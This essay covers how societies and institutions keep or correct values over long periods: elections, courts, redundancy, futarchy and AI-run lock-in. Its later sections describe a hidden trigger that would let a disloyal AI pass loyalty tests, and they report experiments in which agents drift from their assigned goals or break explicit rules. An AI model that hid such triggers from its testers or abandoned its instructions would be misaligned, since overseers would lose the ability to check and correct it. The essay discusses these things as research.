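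Mathematics and grammar probably stay stable mostly because the things they have to fit change slowly. A theorem has to follow from its axioms, and no economic or technical change can alter whether it does. Grammar has to match what other speakers expect, so it needs to change only as fast as those expectations. Law has to keep up with technology, commerce and other laws. Some laws also date more slowly than others. Ho and colleagues point out that the core of the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, has hardly changed since 1946 and still works. By contrast, San Francisco still has obsolete rules on vaudeville houses.

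Hanson gives a similar explanation in *Entrenchit Happens*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that a system that suits a stable problem can last a very long time because people build so much on it that starting again is too much trouble. He cites the tiny set of axioms that mathematicians use out of an astronomical number of possible ones. A reader replies that mathematicians can often translate results from one set of axioms into another, and that established concepts and definitions are much harder to replace. If so, the difficulty of switching does not explain why the axioms have lasted, though it may explain why the concepts have.

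These causes can't be separated cleanly, because there are few systems to compare and they differ in many ways. Most values, however, seem closer to law than to mathematics. The circumstances they apply to keep changing, mistakes take a long time to show, and those who could correct them may gain nothing by it. A few norms are less exposed to these problems. The need for a ban on murder hardly changes from one century to the next, and if a community stops enforcing it, the resulting deaths are soon obvious.

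### What a fixed text secures

A faithfully copied text records earlier values, so a later generation can discover that it has drifted and go back if it wants to. The revival of Hebrew shows how much people can recover from writing. Enthusiasts began to revive it in the late nineteenth century, when nobody had spoken it as an ordinary mother tongue for well over a thousand years, and they could not have done so without the old books. Even so, they had to invent many words, and modern Hebrew differs in many ways from the language of the Bible.

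A preserved text can also bring back values many people thought they had left behind. In 1864 Arizona banned almost all abortions. The ban became unenforceable after the US Supreme Court recognised a constitutional right to abortion in 1973, but it stayed in the state's code. The Court reversed itself in *Dobbs* in 2022, although nobody had changed the relevant words of the Constitution. As Ho and colleagues note, the decision changed which laws states could enforce even though no legislature had acted. In 2024 Arizona's highest court ruled that prosecutors could use the 1864 ban again, and the legislature repealed it within weeks.

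Copying a text accurately does not guarantee that people will keep its meaning or want to live by it. A town that stoned rebellious sons and a town that found the idea unthinkable could have had identical, perfect scrolls of Deuteronomy. Written commentaries can narrow the meaning, but they need interpreters too, whether rabbis, judges or eventually machines. Scribes also cannot learn whether a value still suits the world around them by comparing copies.

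## Elections, courts, science and decision markets

To discover and correct a law that was a mistake from the start, a society needs institutions that let people object to a ruler, a policy or a value, and replace it if the objection holds up. The philosopher Karl Popper's argument for such institutions is the main philosophical case against the view that only selection can keep values adaptive.

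### Removing rulers without violence

In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, Popper (1988) asked how people can design a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He preferred this practical question to "Who should rule?", which political thinkers from Plato to Marx had asked. Democracies let a majority dismiss the government. Popper thought that nobody had invented a better procedure and that voters who have lived under a government have at least some basis for judging it, but he did not claim that the majority is always, or even usually, right.

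Voters' judgment is useful only if they know whom to blame. Popper opposed proportional representation because it tends to produce coalitions whose members share responsibility, and a party that loses its majority may stay in office by finding a small partner. He argued that where two parties alternate, a party that loses two or three times in a row starts searching urgently for new ideas.

A two-party election yields at most one bit of information, as a bankruptcy does, because the government either stays or goes. A century of elections every four years yields at most 25 bits. But between elections the opposition argues about which decisions went wrong, which helps people trace failures to their causes. The losing party also survives and can try again with different policies.

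Popper thought that no majority, however large, should be able to abolish the rule of law that lets people dismiss a government. The physicist David Deutsch, who has developed Popper's ideas, suggests more generally in Naval's interview *David Deutsch* (2023) that perhaps the heart of morality is not to destroy the means of correcting errors, because without them some error will sooner or later be disastrous. Deutsch also says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it is always a mistake to shield an idea from criticism. The two principles are compatible if people may argue against elections as much as they like, but nobody may suspend elections while the argument goes on.

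### Criticism in place of death

In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject* (1968), Popper describes the growth of knowledge as a repeating sequence:

problem → tentative theory → elimination of errors → new problem

Popper thinks the sequence applies to animals as well as to scientists. An animal that acts on a false belief may die as a result. Scientists try to let their theories "die in their stead" by putting them into words that others can examine and reject. Villagers who believe one month of grain is enough may learn otherwise in a famine, but if they have kept a record of sixty harvests, they can find the mistake in an evening and give up the belief before anyone goes hungry.

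Deutsch adds that criticism can reach ideas that natural selection cannot. Evolution has no foresight, so every intermediate step must be a viable organism. Bombardier beetles could evolve to squirt boiling water at their enemies because squirting cold water is already useful and warmer water works better. No animal has evolved to make campfires, Deutsch argues, because part of a campfire is useless. A person can think through many unworkable ideas on the way to a workable one. People should be able to change customs in the same way. A village that lives by raiding could plan to give up raiding, plant more land and make treaties with its neighbours all at once, even if any one of these changes alone would ruin it.

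If this is right, a society can adapt its values without any lineage dying out. A defender of selection could reply that criticism is itself a form of selection. Popper would partly agree, since he describes the sequence as working by both selection and rational criticism. But then, as with Arthur's village, the claim that selection is indispensable holds only if selection doesn't have to involve anyone dying.

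A more damaging reply is that critics eliminate only what they can recognise as wrong. A physicist whose theory predicts the wrong number has to explain the discrepancy, but a popular value may be harmful for centuries without failing any test its supporters would accept. Deutsch accepts that criticism can fail, and his book *The Beginning of Infinity* describes ideas that spread by disabling people's critical faculties and static societies that survive by forbidding change. He insists only that people can solve their problems, not that they will. This answers the claim that nothing except selection could ever work, but it gives little idea how often criticism succeeds.

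Criticism can correct a court's mistakes, but slowly. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation on trains, and only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. The Court published his dissent with its judgment, and lawyers who fought segregation decades later drew on it. In 1954 a unanimous Court ruled against segregated schools. A grid following Toom's rule would have erased a lone dissent like Harlan's within a few steps. A court that publishes dissents follows the majority but preserves the alternative, so a later court can adopt it. But the correction took 58 years, and millions of people lived under segregation in the meantime.

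### The case for overlapping agencies

Someone still has to notice the error, and the political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that governments make this harder when they try to eliminate duplication. His article opens with an airliner that landed safely despite a problem with its rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft. Landau credits airliners' extensive spare capacity for their ability to adapt as well as their reliability.

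Public administrators had the opposite ideal, in which each agency has its own task and nothing overlaps. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) illustrates how reliable each part must then be. If a process has 100 steps that all have to work, and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole process succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. Landau drew on von Neumann's work on unreliable components to argue that each added spare part increases a system's reliability multiplicatively. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, quoted by Farnam Street, gives the example of brakes. If a brake circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand.

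Landau also argues that a policy is an experiment, and that without an alternative running separately nobody can tell whether it was the best choice. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warns that in an organisation with the minimum number of parts, "error could not be detected". Rocket launches are an example. According to Acquisition Talk, the US Defense Department was paying an average of more than $400 million per launch, and it became clear that a launch to low orbit could cost under $100 million only after a rival company, SpaceX, built its own rocket. The blog blames the department's budgeting system for suppressing duplication. A reader objects that the same system also produced the SpaceX contract and three separate ways of delivering nuclear weapons.

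Unlike brake circuits, agencies have staff who can choose how hard to work. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work for leaving out such choices, and models agencies that have their own preferences and set their own level of effort. Suppose five inspectors each miss 10 per cent of errors when they work alone, but 40 per cent when they relax because they know four others are checking. All five will miss an error about once in 98 cases, which is slightly worse than two careful inspectors would do.

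Overlap also conflicts with Popper's demand for clear responsibility. Deutsch complains on the Dwarkesh Podcast that American checks and balances spread responsibility so widely that nobody is ever to blame, whereas the British system concentrates it on the government. He admits that the British system has flaws too, and that during the Brexit dispute the courts, Parliament and the government all blamed one another. A country could avoid much of the conflict between overlap and clear responsibility by letting many bodies look for errors while making one body responsible for correcting them. For example, several newspapers and audit offices can investigate the same ministry without obscuring who runs it.

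### When five bodies make the same mistake

Suppose five bodies examine a policy, and each misses a serious error 10 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases.

A single cause can make all five bodies fail at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes the usual way to estimate its effect, by splitting the failure rate into a shared part and an independent part. If 5 per cent of each body's failures are shared, the shared part is 5 per cent of 10 per cent, or 0.5 per cent. All five bodies then miss the error about once in 200 cases, some 500 times as often as if their failures were independent.

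| Number of bodies | All miss it, if failures are independent | All miss it, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 71 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 |

Adding more bodies beyond the third helps very little. Halving the shared part would help far more, because all five would then miss the error only once in 400 cases.

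Redundant parts in real machines can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008) describes an airliner with three electrical power channels, each of which failed about once in a thousand flights. If the failures had been independent, all three channels would have failed together about once in 1.2 billion flights. In service, they failed together several hundred times as often. Similar parts wear out at similar ages, and a mechanic who assembles one channel wrongly may make the same mistake on the others.

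A shared culture is a common cause of this kind. In England in 1850, Parliament, the courts, the Church, the universities and the newspapers had different jobs and often disagreed. But men ran nearly all of them, and most of these men had grown up believing that a husband should control his wife's property. If that belief was mistaken, similar men in a sixth institution would not have noticed. For deep values, the shared part of the failure rate may be much larger than 5 per cent. At 50 per cent, all five bodies miss the error once in 20 cases, and at 100 per cent they are no better than one.

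Cherry & Associates also describe a crew that switched off every generator because the electrical frequency seemed wrong. The generators were fine, but the one meter used for all of them was faulty. Institutions that judge policies by the same mistaken value can likewise all misjudge a policy, even if they are careful and independent in every other respect.

Aircraft designers reduce this danger by using different kinds of equipment for the same job. The BAe 146 airliner has two engine-driven generators, a third driven by a small auxiliary engine, a fourth driven hydraulically, and a battery. A civilisation could similarly protect foreign critics, dissenting minorities and old texts, whose assumptions all differ in some ways from those of its main institutions. But dissimilar parts add weight and expense to an aircraft, and in a civilisation they may bring back competition between communities.

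More watchers also raise more false alarms. If each of the five bodies wrongly objects to 10 per cent of sound policies, and any one objection can stop a policy, about 41 per cent of sound policies will fail. Requiring three of the five to agree cuts this to less than 1 per cent, but raises the chance of missing a real error from one in 100,000 to nearly 1 per cent, even when all failures are independent. Bednar (2012), in *Redundancy*, raises the same problem about the safeguards of federal states. Members exploit the union if punishment is too rare and grow frustrated with it if punishment is too frequent.

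### How a mistaken value comes to light

Failed predictions reveal many factual errors. A village that expects its grain to last until spring knows by spring whether it was right. A value such as "strangers have no claim on our grain" predicts nothing, so nobody can refute it in this way. Popper's account of criticism uses truth, meaning agreement with the facts, as its standard, and philosophers disagree about whether values have a comparable one.

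People nevertheless find fault with values, often by testing the factual beliefs behind them. If the villagers refuse to feed strangers because they think strangers bring disease, evidence about disease bears on the rule. They may also find that the rule conflicts with another of their beliefs, such as that no child should starve. A reader of Overcoming Bias points out that people can keep adjusting conflicting aims until further thought no longer changes them, which moral philosophers call reflective equilibrium. The reply on the blog was that we could do this but are not doing it. Even if we did, coherence would not be enough, because a cruel code can also be coherent.

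Complaints from the people who bear the consequences are probably the best evidence, because these people notice harm that others have reason to overlook. A society can hear them only if it lets them speak and thinks their suffering matters, and the mistaken value may be the belief that their suffering doesn't matter. People who have not been born yet cannot complain, which is a serious gap for norms whose harm appears after a century. None of these methods measures whether a value is adaptive.

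### Wives' property in England

Until the late nineteenth century, English common law gave a husband his wife's earnings and most of her movable property. The philosopher John Stuart Mill attacked the subordination of wives in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). Parliament let wives keep their earnings in 1870 and gave them much the same property rights as single women in 1882.

On one reading, this corrected an error. Wives had complained about the old law, and it conflicted with the principle that adults own what they earn, which its defenders applied to everyone else. Many of those defenders also believed that women were unfit to manage money or to study, and this proved wrong once women had the chance to do both. Mill had anticipated Landau's argument when he wrote that experience could not count in favour of the subordination of women, since nobody had ever tried an alternative.

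On the other reading, the reform was part of a drift towards lower fertility. A reader of Overcoming Bias notes that the French philosopher Auguste Comte had warned by the 1850s that equality between the sexes would endanger humanity's survival, and concludes that Comte reasoned correctly and Mill did not. Births in England and Wales did fall, from nearly five per woman in the early 1870s to fewer than two in the 1930s.

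The timing alone does not show that equality was responsible. French births had been falling since the late eighteenth century, and kept falling under a civil code that required wives to obey their husbands. English births rose again to almost three per woman in 1964, 36 years after women gained the vote on equal terms with men. Another contributor replied to the reader that one person's correct conclusion does not show that reason reliably leads to correct conclusions. This applies to Comte as much as to Mill, since many people have predicted that one reform or another would ruin civilisation.

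The two readings are compatible because they use different standards. The reform could have been just, yet maladaptive by the standard of descendants. It was not value drift if the reasons for it actually persuaded people, though some of the change surely had other causes, such as the growth of paid work outside the home. People today also cannot judge the outcome independently, because the reform helped form the values they grew up with. Still, the old law's defenders made factual claims that turned out to be false, and the complaints came from the people who knew the law best. This is about as strong as evidence can be that a change in values was a correction. Whether the reform was adaptive is a separate question that nobody has yet settled.

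### Dumb and managed evolution

Hanson's main concern is adaptiveness, and he doubts that ordinary debate will protect it. In a comment on Overcoming Bias, he lists three levels at which people could intervene: particular trends, the conditions under which cultures evolve, and the institutions that steer them. His recent proposals focus on institutions.

Overcoming Bias' *A Governance Innovation Crisis* separates two ways of keeping a culture adaptive. "Dumb" evolution is the traditional one, which relies on selection among varied cultures. In "managed" evolution, a culture uses reason to pursue a goal that is close enough to adaptiveness. Hanson divides each into two options:

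| Kind of evolution | Option | What the culture does |
|---|---|---|
| Dumb | Tradition | Forbids people to question inherited customs |
| Dumb | Rationalise | Lets elites question customs, but rewards them for finding reasons to keep them |
| Managed | Aligned goal | Pursues an inspiring goal that tends to go with long-term survival |
| Managed | Adaption direct | Measures adaptiveness and pursues it openly |

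Hanson asked poll respondents and eight AI language models which option was most promising. Both groups favoured an aligned goal, which about half the poll respondents chose. This is evidence of what people like, not that the option would work.

He prefers a goal that merely correlates with adaptiveness, because adaptiveness itself is hard to measure and few people would make sacrifices for it. They might make sacrifices for a goal they regard as sacred, and be ashamed to abandon it. His examples are medical immortality and having a million people live in space. A collapse of civilisation would probably delay either achievement, so a society that wants one of them soon has a reason to avoid collapse.

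In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that to steer culture deliberately, people would have to learn much more about how cultures change and how to manage them. They would also need governments that reliably achieve the goals they are given, and they would have to value adaptiveness more, either directly or through an associated goal. He suggests learning from companies first, and using either futarchy or rule by profit-making organisations for government. He considers the change in values the hardest of the three tasks.

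### Voting on goals and betting on policies

Futarchy is Hanson's proposal that people should vote on goals and let betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. Traders in these markets expect to profit from judging correctly whether a policy will work.

Suppose a country's voters choose a welfare index that runs from 0 to 100 and combines health, income and the number of children growing up in safety. Parliament then considers an allowance for parents. The government opens two markets in a contract that will pay one dollar for each point on the index in twenty years. Trades in the first market count only if the country adopts the allowance, and trades in the second count only if it does not.

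If the contract trades at $63 in the first market and $60 in the second, traders expect the allowance to add three points, so the country adopts it. The government cancels all trades in the second market and returns the money. If the index reaches 66 in twenty years, anyone who bought at $63 makes $3 on each contract. Before the decision, a trader who thought $63 was too high could have sold contracts and helped push the price down. Traders of any rank can thus profit from finding an error in the forecast, and their trades can correct it before the policy harms anyone.

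The difference between the two prices can misrepresent the allowance's effect. If traders think Parliament will adopt the allowance only in a strong economy, they will expect a higher index whenever it passes, even if the allowance itself has no effect. The country could reduce this problem by deciding a small share of proposals by lottery and letting trades count only in those cases, since the result of a lottery does not depend on the economy. It would then have to adopt some policies it had good reason to think were bad.

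Hanson also proposes markets in the future adaptive success of small groups. Leaders would be paid more when their group's price rose and fired when it fell. A group could see from a falling price that its values were becoming maladaptive, long before it died out. But leaders would be tempted to raise the price in unwelcome ways, for example by expelling members who are unlikely to have children.

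### Very long horizons

The norms that worry Hanson may take two hundred years to cause harm, and traders have little reason to price such distant events accurately. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, the gain from correcting a $10 mispricing is worth about $5.50 today if the contract pays out in twenty years, but less than 3 cents if it pays out in two hundred.

The designers could largely remove this obstacle by investing the traders' stakes in shares until the contract pays out, so that nobody loses a return by waiting. Traders also do not need to live for two hundred years, because they can sell their contracts to others. But each trader then has to guess what the next generation of traders will believe, and for most of the two centuries there is no result to check those guesses against. A false belief shared by traders and voters would affect every price in that period, just as it would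 affect five institutions staffed by similar people.

It would also be impossible to know whether such markets were reliable. If a hundred firms made five-year forecasts for a century, they would produce 2,000 results, enough to show which methods work. A single world civilisation making two-hundred-year forecasts would produce only five results in a thousand years. Hanson's plan to start with firms is sensible for this reason, though the lessons may not transfer. One of his readers on Overcoming Bias points out that a company can define its membership, leadership and objectives, whereas a modern society cannot easily decide who is in charge or which values count as adaptive. Hanson says in *A Governance Innovation Crisis* that no form of government has yet proved competent enough.

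Another commenter thinks that because data is scarce, people should hesitate to change the deep norms of very large cultures on the basis of an argument that sounds good. This advice would also have protected the old law on wives' property.

### Goals that drift

Futarchy keeps policies in line with the goals people vote for, but it does not stop those goals from changing. If voters' values drift, a more competent government will pursue the drifted values more effectively.

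Hanson's reply is to choose concrete goals that people would be ashamed to drop. A million people living in space is easier to verify than "a flourishing culture", and harder to reinterpret. A civilisation could still meet the letter of this goal by crowding a million people into orbiting barracks that could not survive without supplies from Earth. Once the goal was met, it would also stop being useful, and the next generation would have to agree on another. A goal that never changes would avoid this, but it raises the problem of lock-in.

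A reader of Overcoming Bias proposes a compromise in which institutions compete and evolve within limits set by principles such as individual liberty and democratic accountability. The reader adds that these principles must be abstract enough not to lock in today's institutions. But later generations find abstract principles easiest to reinterpret, as Hanson observed about sacred texts. Popper's one protected rule may resist this better than most, because it is abstract about policy but specific about procedure, and everyone can see whether a defeated government has left office.

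### Who pays for upkeep

Hanson has argued that Darwinian evolution, in which less decayed versions replace more decayed ones, is the only force against decay ever observed. A retired engineer replied on Overcoming Bias with the example of ALL-IN-1, an office email system the engineer had run for about ten years for part of the chemical company DuPont. In that time the company replaced the hardware, the operating system changed versions, and the users turned over more than once. The system kept its form because someone compared it with a specification and paid for the work. It ended when its manufacturer stopped investing in it, though it had not lost to a better product.

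An engineer distinguishes things that wear out from things that people abandon while they still work. The two look the same afterwards but need different remedies, since better engineering does not help if the money has stopped. By this argument, markets, elections and courts also need upkeep, and Hanson does not specify in his proposals who would fund it. Another reader made a similar point about repair in general, that engineers also replace more decayed parts with less decayed ones when they repair a bridge. The reply was that the products still decay, which is true, but so do organisms.

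Ten years is a very short test. Suppose each generation has a 99 per cent chance of continuing to fund a corrector, and that funding never resumes once it stops. The chance that the corrector is still running after 10,000 years, or 400 generations, is about 2 per cent. To last a million years, it would have to be far more reliable than any human institution has been. Its funders also have the most reason to stop paying when it finds fault with them.

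The calculation is much less discouraging if a later generation can restart correction after an earlier one abandoned it. In the drift model, a long lapse does no lasting damage if the reference survives. The Macedonians suppressed Athenian democracy in 322 BC, and for most of the next two thousand years no large state let its people vote a government out. Throughout that time, copyists preserved the speech in which Pericles said that only a few may originate a policy but all can judge it, and Popper quoted that line in 1988.

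## An AI-run institution that stores its founding values

Elections, courts and markets last only as long as each new generation chooses to keep them. An AI-run institution could avoid such handovers because the same system, or an exact copy, could run it indefinitely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one reason to want such an institution in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he considered what would happen to an advanced civilisation that did not direct its own evolution.

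Bostrom imagines a future in which minds run on computers and can copy themselves. Minds that only work have more time to earn and make copies than minds that also spend time on friendship, art or play, so they gradually take over. In a bleaker version, people replace parts of their minds one by one with standard modules that do the job better, until the economy is full of intelligent activity that nobody experiences. Bostrom fears that ample selection will remove whatever does not help a mind compete, unlike Hanson, who fears that too little selection will let values drift.

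A community that valued play could not preserve it by staying out of the competition, because the community would lose ground to everyone else. Bostrom concludes that under some conditions the only remedy is a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits give a competitive advantage. Enforcing such a policy would require what he calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A democratic world government could be one. But a singleton that controls everyone else's evolution must also keep its own values from drifting, and it has no rival to replace it if it fails.

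### Four steps to a permanent constitution

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023) describes how an institution might preserve its founding values with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The paper covers what would be feasible and mostly leaves aside whether anyone will try it. Riedel's earlier *Value lock-in notes* (2021) argues that such an AI could permanently fix its own goals, but it assumes that stable, goal-directed AGI exists, which is the most doubtful part of the plan.

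William MacAskill condenses the plan in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent would take four steps:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for instance by building all military and police robots to obey the constitution and to consult the AGI in disputes.
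3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs in service still have the goals they started with.

Only the third step concerns storage. The others depend on what working agents do, and the evidence for them is much weaker.

### Storing a mind along with the text

Scribes could copy Deuteronomy perfectly, but they could not ask the people who wrote it about unforeseen cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution store something that could answer such questions. If engineers learn to emulate human brains in a computer, the institution could store emulations of its founders and question them. Otherwise, an AGI could spend years discussing edge cases with the founders and record enough about them to predict their views on new cases.

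MacAskill compares the fourth step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But in 1791, less than three years after the Constitution came into force, Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to create a national bank and Madison argued that it did not. Perfect copies of their minds would have preserved that disagreement, so an institution that stored its founders' minds would still need a rule for deciding between them. It would be wise to write that rule while the founders are alive.

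### A petabyte for a billion years

A reader of *AGI and Lock-in* asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte of data, or 8 quadrillion bits, free of errors for a billion years. Finnveden answered with a rough calculation based on a published error rate for computer memory, which works out to about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per bit per day. He imagines a system that stores N copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value once a day.

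With one copy, a given bit has only a 0.4 per cent chance of going a billion years without an error. With three, the stored bit is lost if two copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about

3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²²

With five, three copies must flip on the same day, and the probability falls to about

10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻³²

Multiplying by the number of days and the number of bits gives the expected damage to the whole petabyte:

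| Copies of each bit | After a million years | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 44 trillion wrong bits | About half of all bits wrong |
| 3 | About 2,000 wrong bits | About 2 million wrong bits |
| 5 | 1 chance in 10 million of any error | 1 chance in 10,000 of any error |

Earthquakes and careless technicians destroy whole machines, so Finnveden also puts the data at five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its copy on a given day, and staff replace a lost copy within a day, the data has a 99.96 per cent chance of surviving the billion years. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. The same reader then asked whether a civilisation using 96 per cent of its storage for spare copies would be at a disadvantage to rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files need this much redundancy, such as the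 minds of a few decision-makers.

The estimate assumes that a functioning civilisation supplies electricity and replaces worn-out hardware, that the voting almost never fails, and that errors are independent. The institution can check its copies only slightly less often than Finnveden proposes. With monthly votes, five copies have about a 9 per cent chance of at least one error in a billion years, and with yearly votes they would accumulate about 13 errors.

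Independence between the copies matters far more than their number. If one site loss in a thousand came from a cause that destroyed all five copies at once, such as a faulty software update, the data would last about 2,700 years on average. Adding copies at more sites would not help because the same cause would destroy them too, just as a sixth institution run by similar people does not catch what the other five miss.

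Even so, the argument about storage is strong. Designers can reduce the risk of a fault shared by every site by using different hardware and software in different places and keeping some copies offline. A million years is also a thousandth of the period Finnveden considered.

### Correct processing can change a goal

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs as intended. It does not prevent changes that result from running a program correctly, such as those an AI undergoes as it learns. An AI that protects a river has to learn about new pollutants, new laws and new ways of deceiving inspectors. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of intuitions, rules of thumb and habits of thought. If an AGI does the same, some of what it learns about the world may change its values.

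One reader asked whether value drift would stop being a problem if designers could separate an AGI's goals from the rest of its mind. The AGI could then learn without changing its goals, and lock-in would be the default. Finnveden agreed that an institution would then only need to store the values file with enough redundancy, and that most of the paper's discussion of drift would be unnecessary. The paper mainly assumes that no such clean separation exists.

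Keeping goals in a separate file would help less than this exchange implies, for a reason the paper itself gives. Separation prevents learning from overwriting the goals, but goals refer to things in the world through concepts, and learning changes concepts. Suppose the protected file contains the instruction that no person should go hungry, and centuries later the AGI learns to run copies of people on computers. The file is intact, but the AGI has to decide whether a copy is a person and whether slowing it down for lack of electricity counts as hunger. Rabbis faced the same kind of question when they had to decide who counted as a rebellious son.

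### Resets, votes and supervisors

Since nobody can guarantee that an individual AGI will keep its goals, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman look for ways to keep the institution stable when some members' goals drift. Most of their methods rely on restoring officials to an earlier state, which no human institution can do.

For routine work, the institution can reset each AI to a thoroughly tested version as often as it likes. An AI that regulates traffic and is reset every day never accumulates more than a day of change. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution can start a copy of the original AI, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for a ruling.

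But somebody has to decide what the copy needs to know, and an official whose values have drifted could mislead it. The paper proposes starting several copies, informing them in different ways, letting some advise on how to inform the others, and having them debate the result.

Daily resets would not work for research, which takes longer than a day and builds on what was learned before. Instead, copies of the AI that know less about the subject would supervise those that know more and approve each new idea or design. The supervisors may not understand every step, but they might still notice a catastrophic one.

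A majority vote among AIs with slightly different backgrounds would remove drift that is effectively random, but not the errors they share, and copies of one mind would share many. Redundant judgement therefore works best when the judges differ, even though redundant storage works best when every copy is identical. An institution with more varied officials catches more mistakes, but it also ends up with more versions of its founding values.

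Another reader described an error that all these checks might miss. A civilisation has permanently committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it depends on a reasoning flaw that all the civilisation's AIs share, so the reset copies accept it too, and the civilisation rebuilds itself to produce something other than pleasure.

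A cautious institution could forbid reasoning that might change its values, which in the extreme would mean halting philosophy. The same reader doubted that anyone could build a filter for such reasoning, since new technologies keep raising philosophical questions about how to use them. Finnveden described a version in which most AIs do narrow jobs, a few develop technology, and none does anything resembling ethics, but said it seemed a bad idea. He guesses that competent civilisations that try to get philosophical questions right would mostly succeed, provided they stay open-minded and repeat their reasoning under many different conditions.

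### Checking loyalty

An institution could test how its AIs behave in simulated emergencies. Because the testers would be at least as capable as the AI being tested, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect them to notice any clue that would reveal the test.

However, testers cannot fake some clues. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody can feasibly recover very large primes from their product. A disloyal AI could therefore behave well until somebody showed it the factors of a certain published number. The testers could never produce that signal, so they would never see the behaviour it triggered. The paper proposes supervising any AI that meets an input its testers could not have generated, and examining its internal computations directly.

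Such examination would also help protect against arguments that corrupt those who hear them. If testers had to study such an argument to find out why an AI had changed, it might corrupt them too. A tool that showed only that the AI's goals had changed would let them reset it without learning why. Researchers have worked out in detail how small parts of neural networks function, and the paper predicts that AGIs will extend this work to whole networks. Success is more likely than not, according to the paper, if the institution is willing to choose its AIs partly for being easy to interpret.

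In some respects, the institution would have an easier task than present-day AI companies. It could use AI of roughly human ability, accept slow and expensive methods, and ban more capable systems that it could not check. Its AIs' values would also not need to match the founders' exactly, because founders might rather pass their values to an AGI once, with slight errors, than through thousands of human generations, with errors each time.

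### Agents with a goal they can still read

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), by Rauno Arike and colleagues, tested whether AI agents keep to an assigned goal during long tasks. The agents received a goal in their standing instructions, then traded stocks in a simulation while under pressure to pursue competing goals. All the models drifted to some degree. The best agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (about 75,000 words) in the hardest setting. As the record of earlier steps grew longer, the agents became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained, and this tendency was correlated with drift.

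Neither the text of the goal nor the model's weights changed during these runs, yet some agents stopped pursuing the goal even though they could still read it. This is the clearest evidence so far that preserving values and acting on them are separate problems. It also supports the case for resets, since clearing the record would return each agent to its starting state.

Resets work less well if the new agent has to read its predecessor's files. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, and most resisted the pressure. But many drifted when they had to continue a record that a weaker, drifting agent had begun, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. An institution that briefs a fresh copy from a corrupted official's notes could pass on the corruption.

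In a third experiment, *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three models long programming tasks with explicit rules. The models broke a rule more often when it conflicted with values they already held strongly, such as security and privacy. They drifted away from their instructions and towards the values they had learned in training. A vote among copies of a model would not correct this drift, because training pulls all the copies the same way. Whether the drift does harm depends on whether the instructions or the trained values are better. A founder who wrote a cruel rule might, on reflection, be glad that the agents resisted it.

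These experiments provide almost no evidence about how agents would behave over millennia. A million years contains nearly two billion stretches of five hours, and newer models have already superseded those in the tests. Running many copies at once could narrow the gap a little. Testers would need to observe about 4.3 million agent-years without a failure to show with reasonable confidence that agents go permanently wrong fewer than seven times in ten million years of service, and 4.3 million copies could supply those in a year. But one-year trials, however many are run, cannot reveal a change that takes a century to develop, or the effect of an argument that nobody will invent for another thousand years.

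### Disasters and rivals

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of escaping such disasters for a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an AI-run civilisation would have much better odds. The pathogens that cause pandemics do not infect computers. Asteroids and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

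Human opponents are harder to rule out, and the paper deals with them by assuming that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. The institution can then stay in power by preventing others from developing weapons of mass destruction, building up a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it does not control.

In the extreme case, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person constantly. The paper gives a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for hardware with at least the estimated processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people would have cost some $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so this surveillance would probably become affordable before long. Identical AI guards would all be vulnerable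 to the same attack, and the paper's main remaining uncertainty is whether a computer attack could cripple a world with such centralised power.

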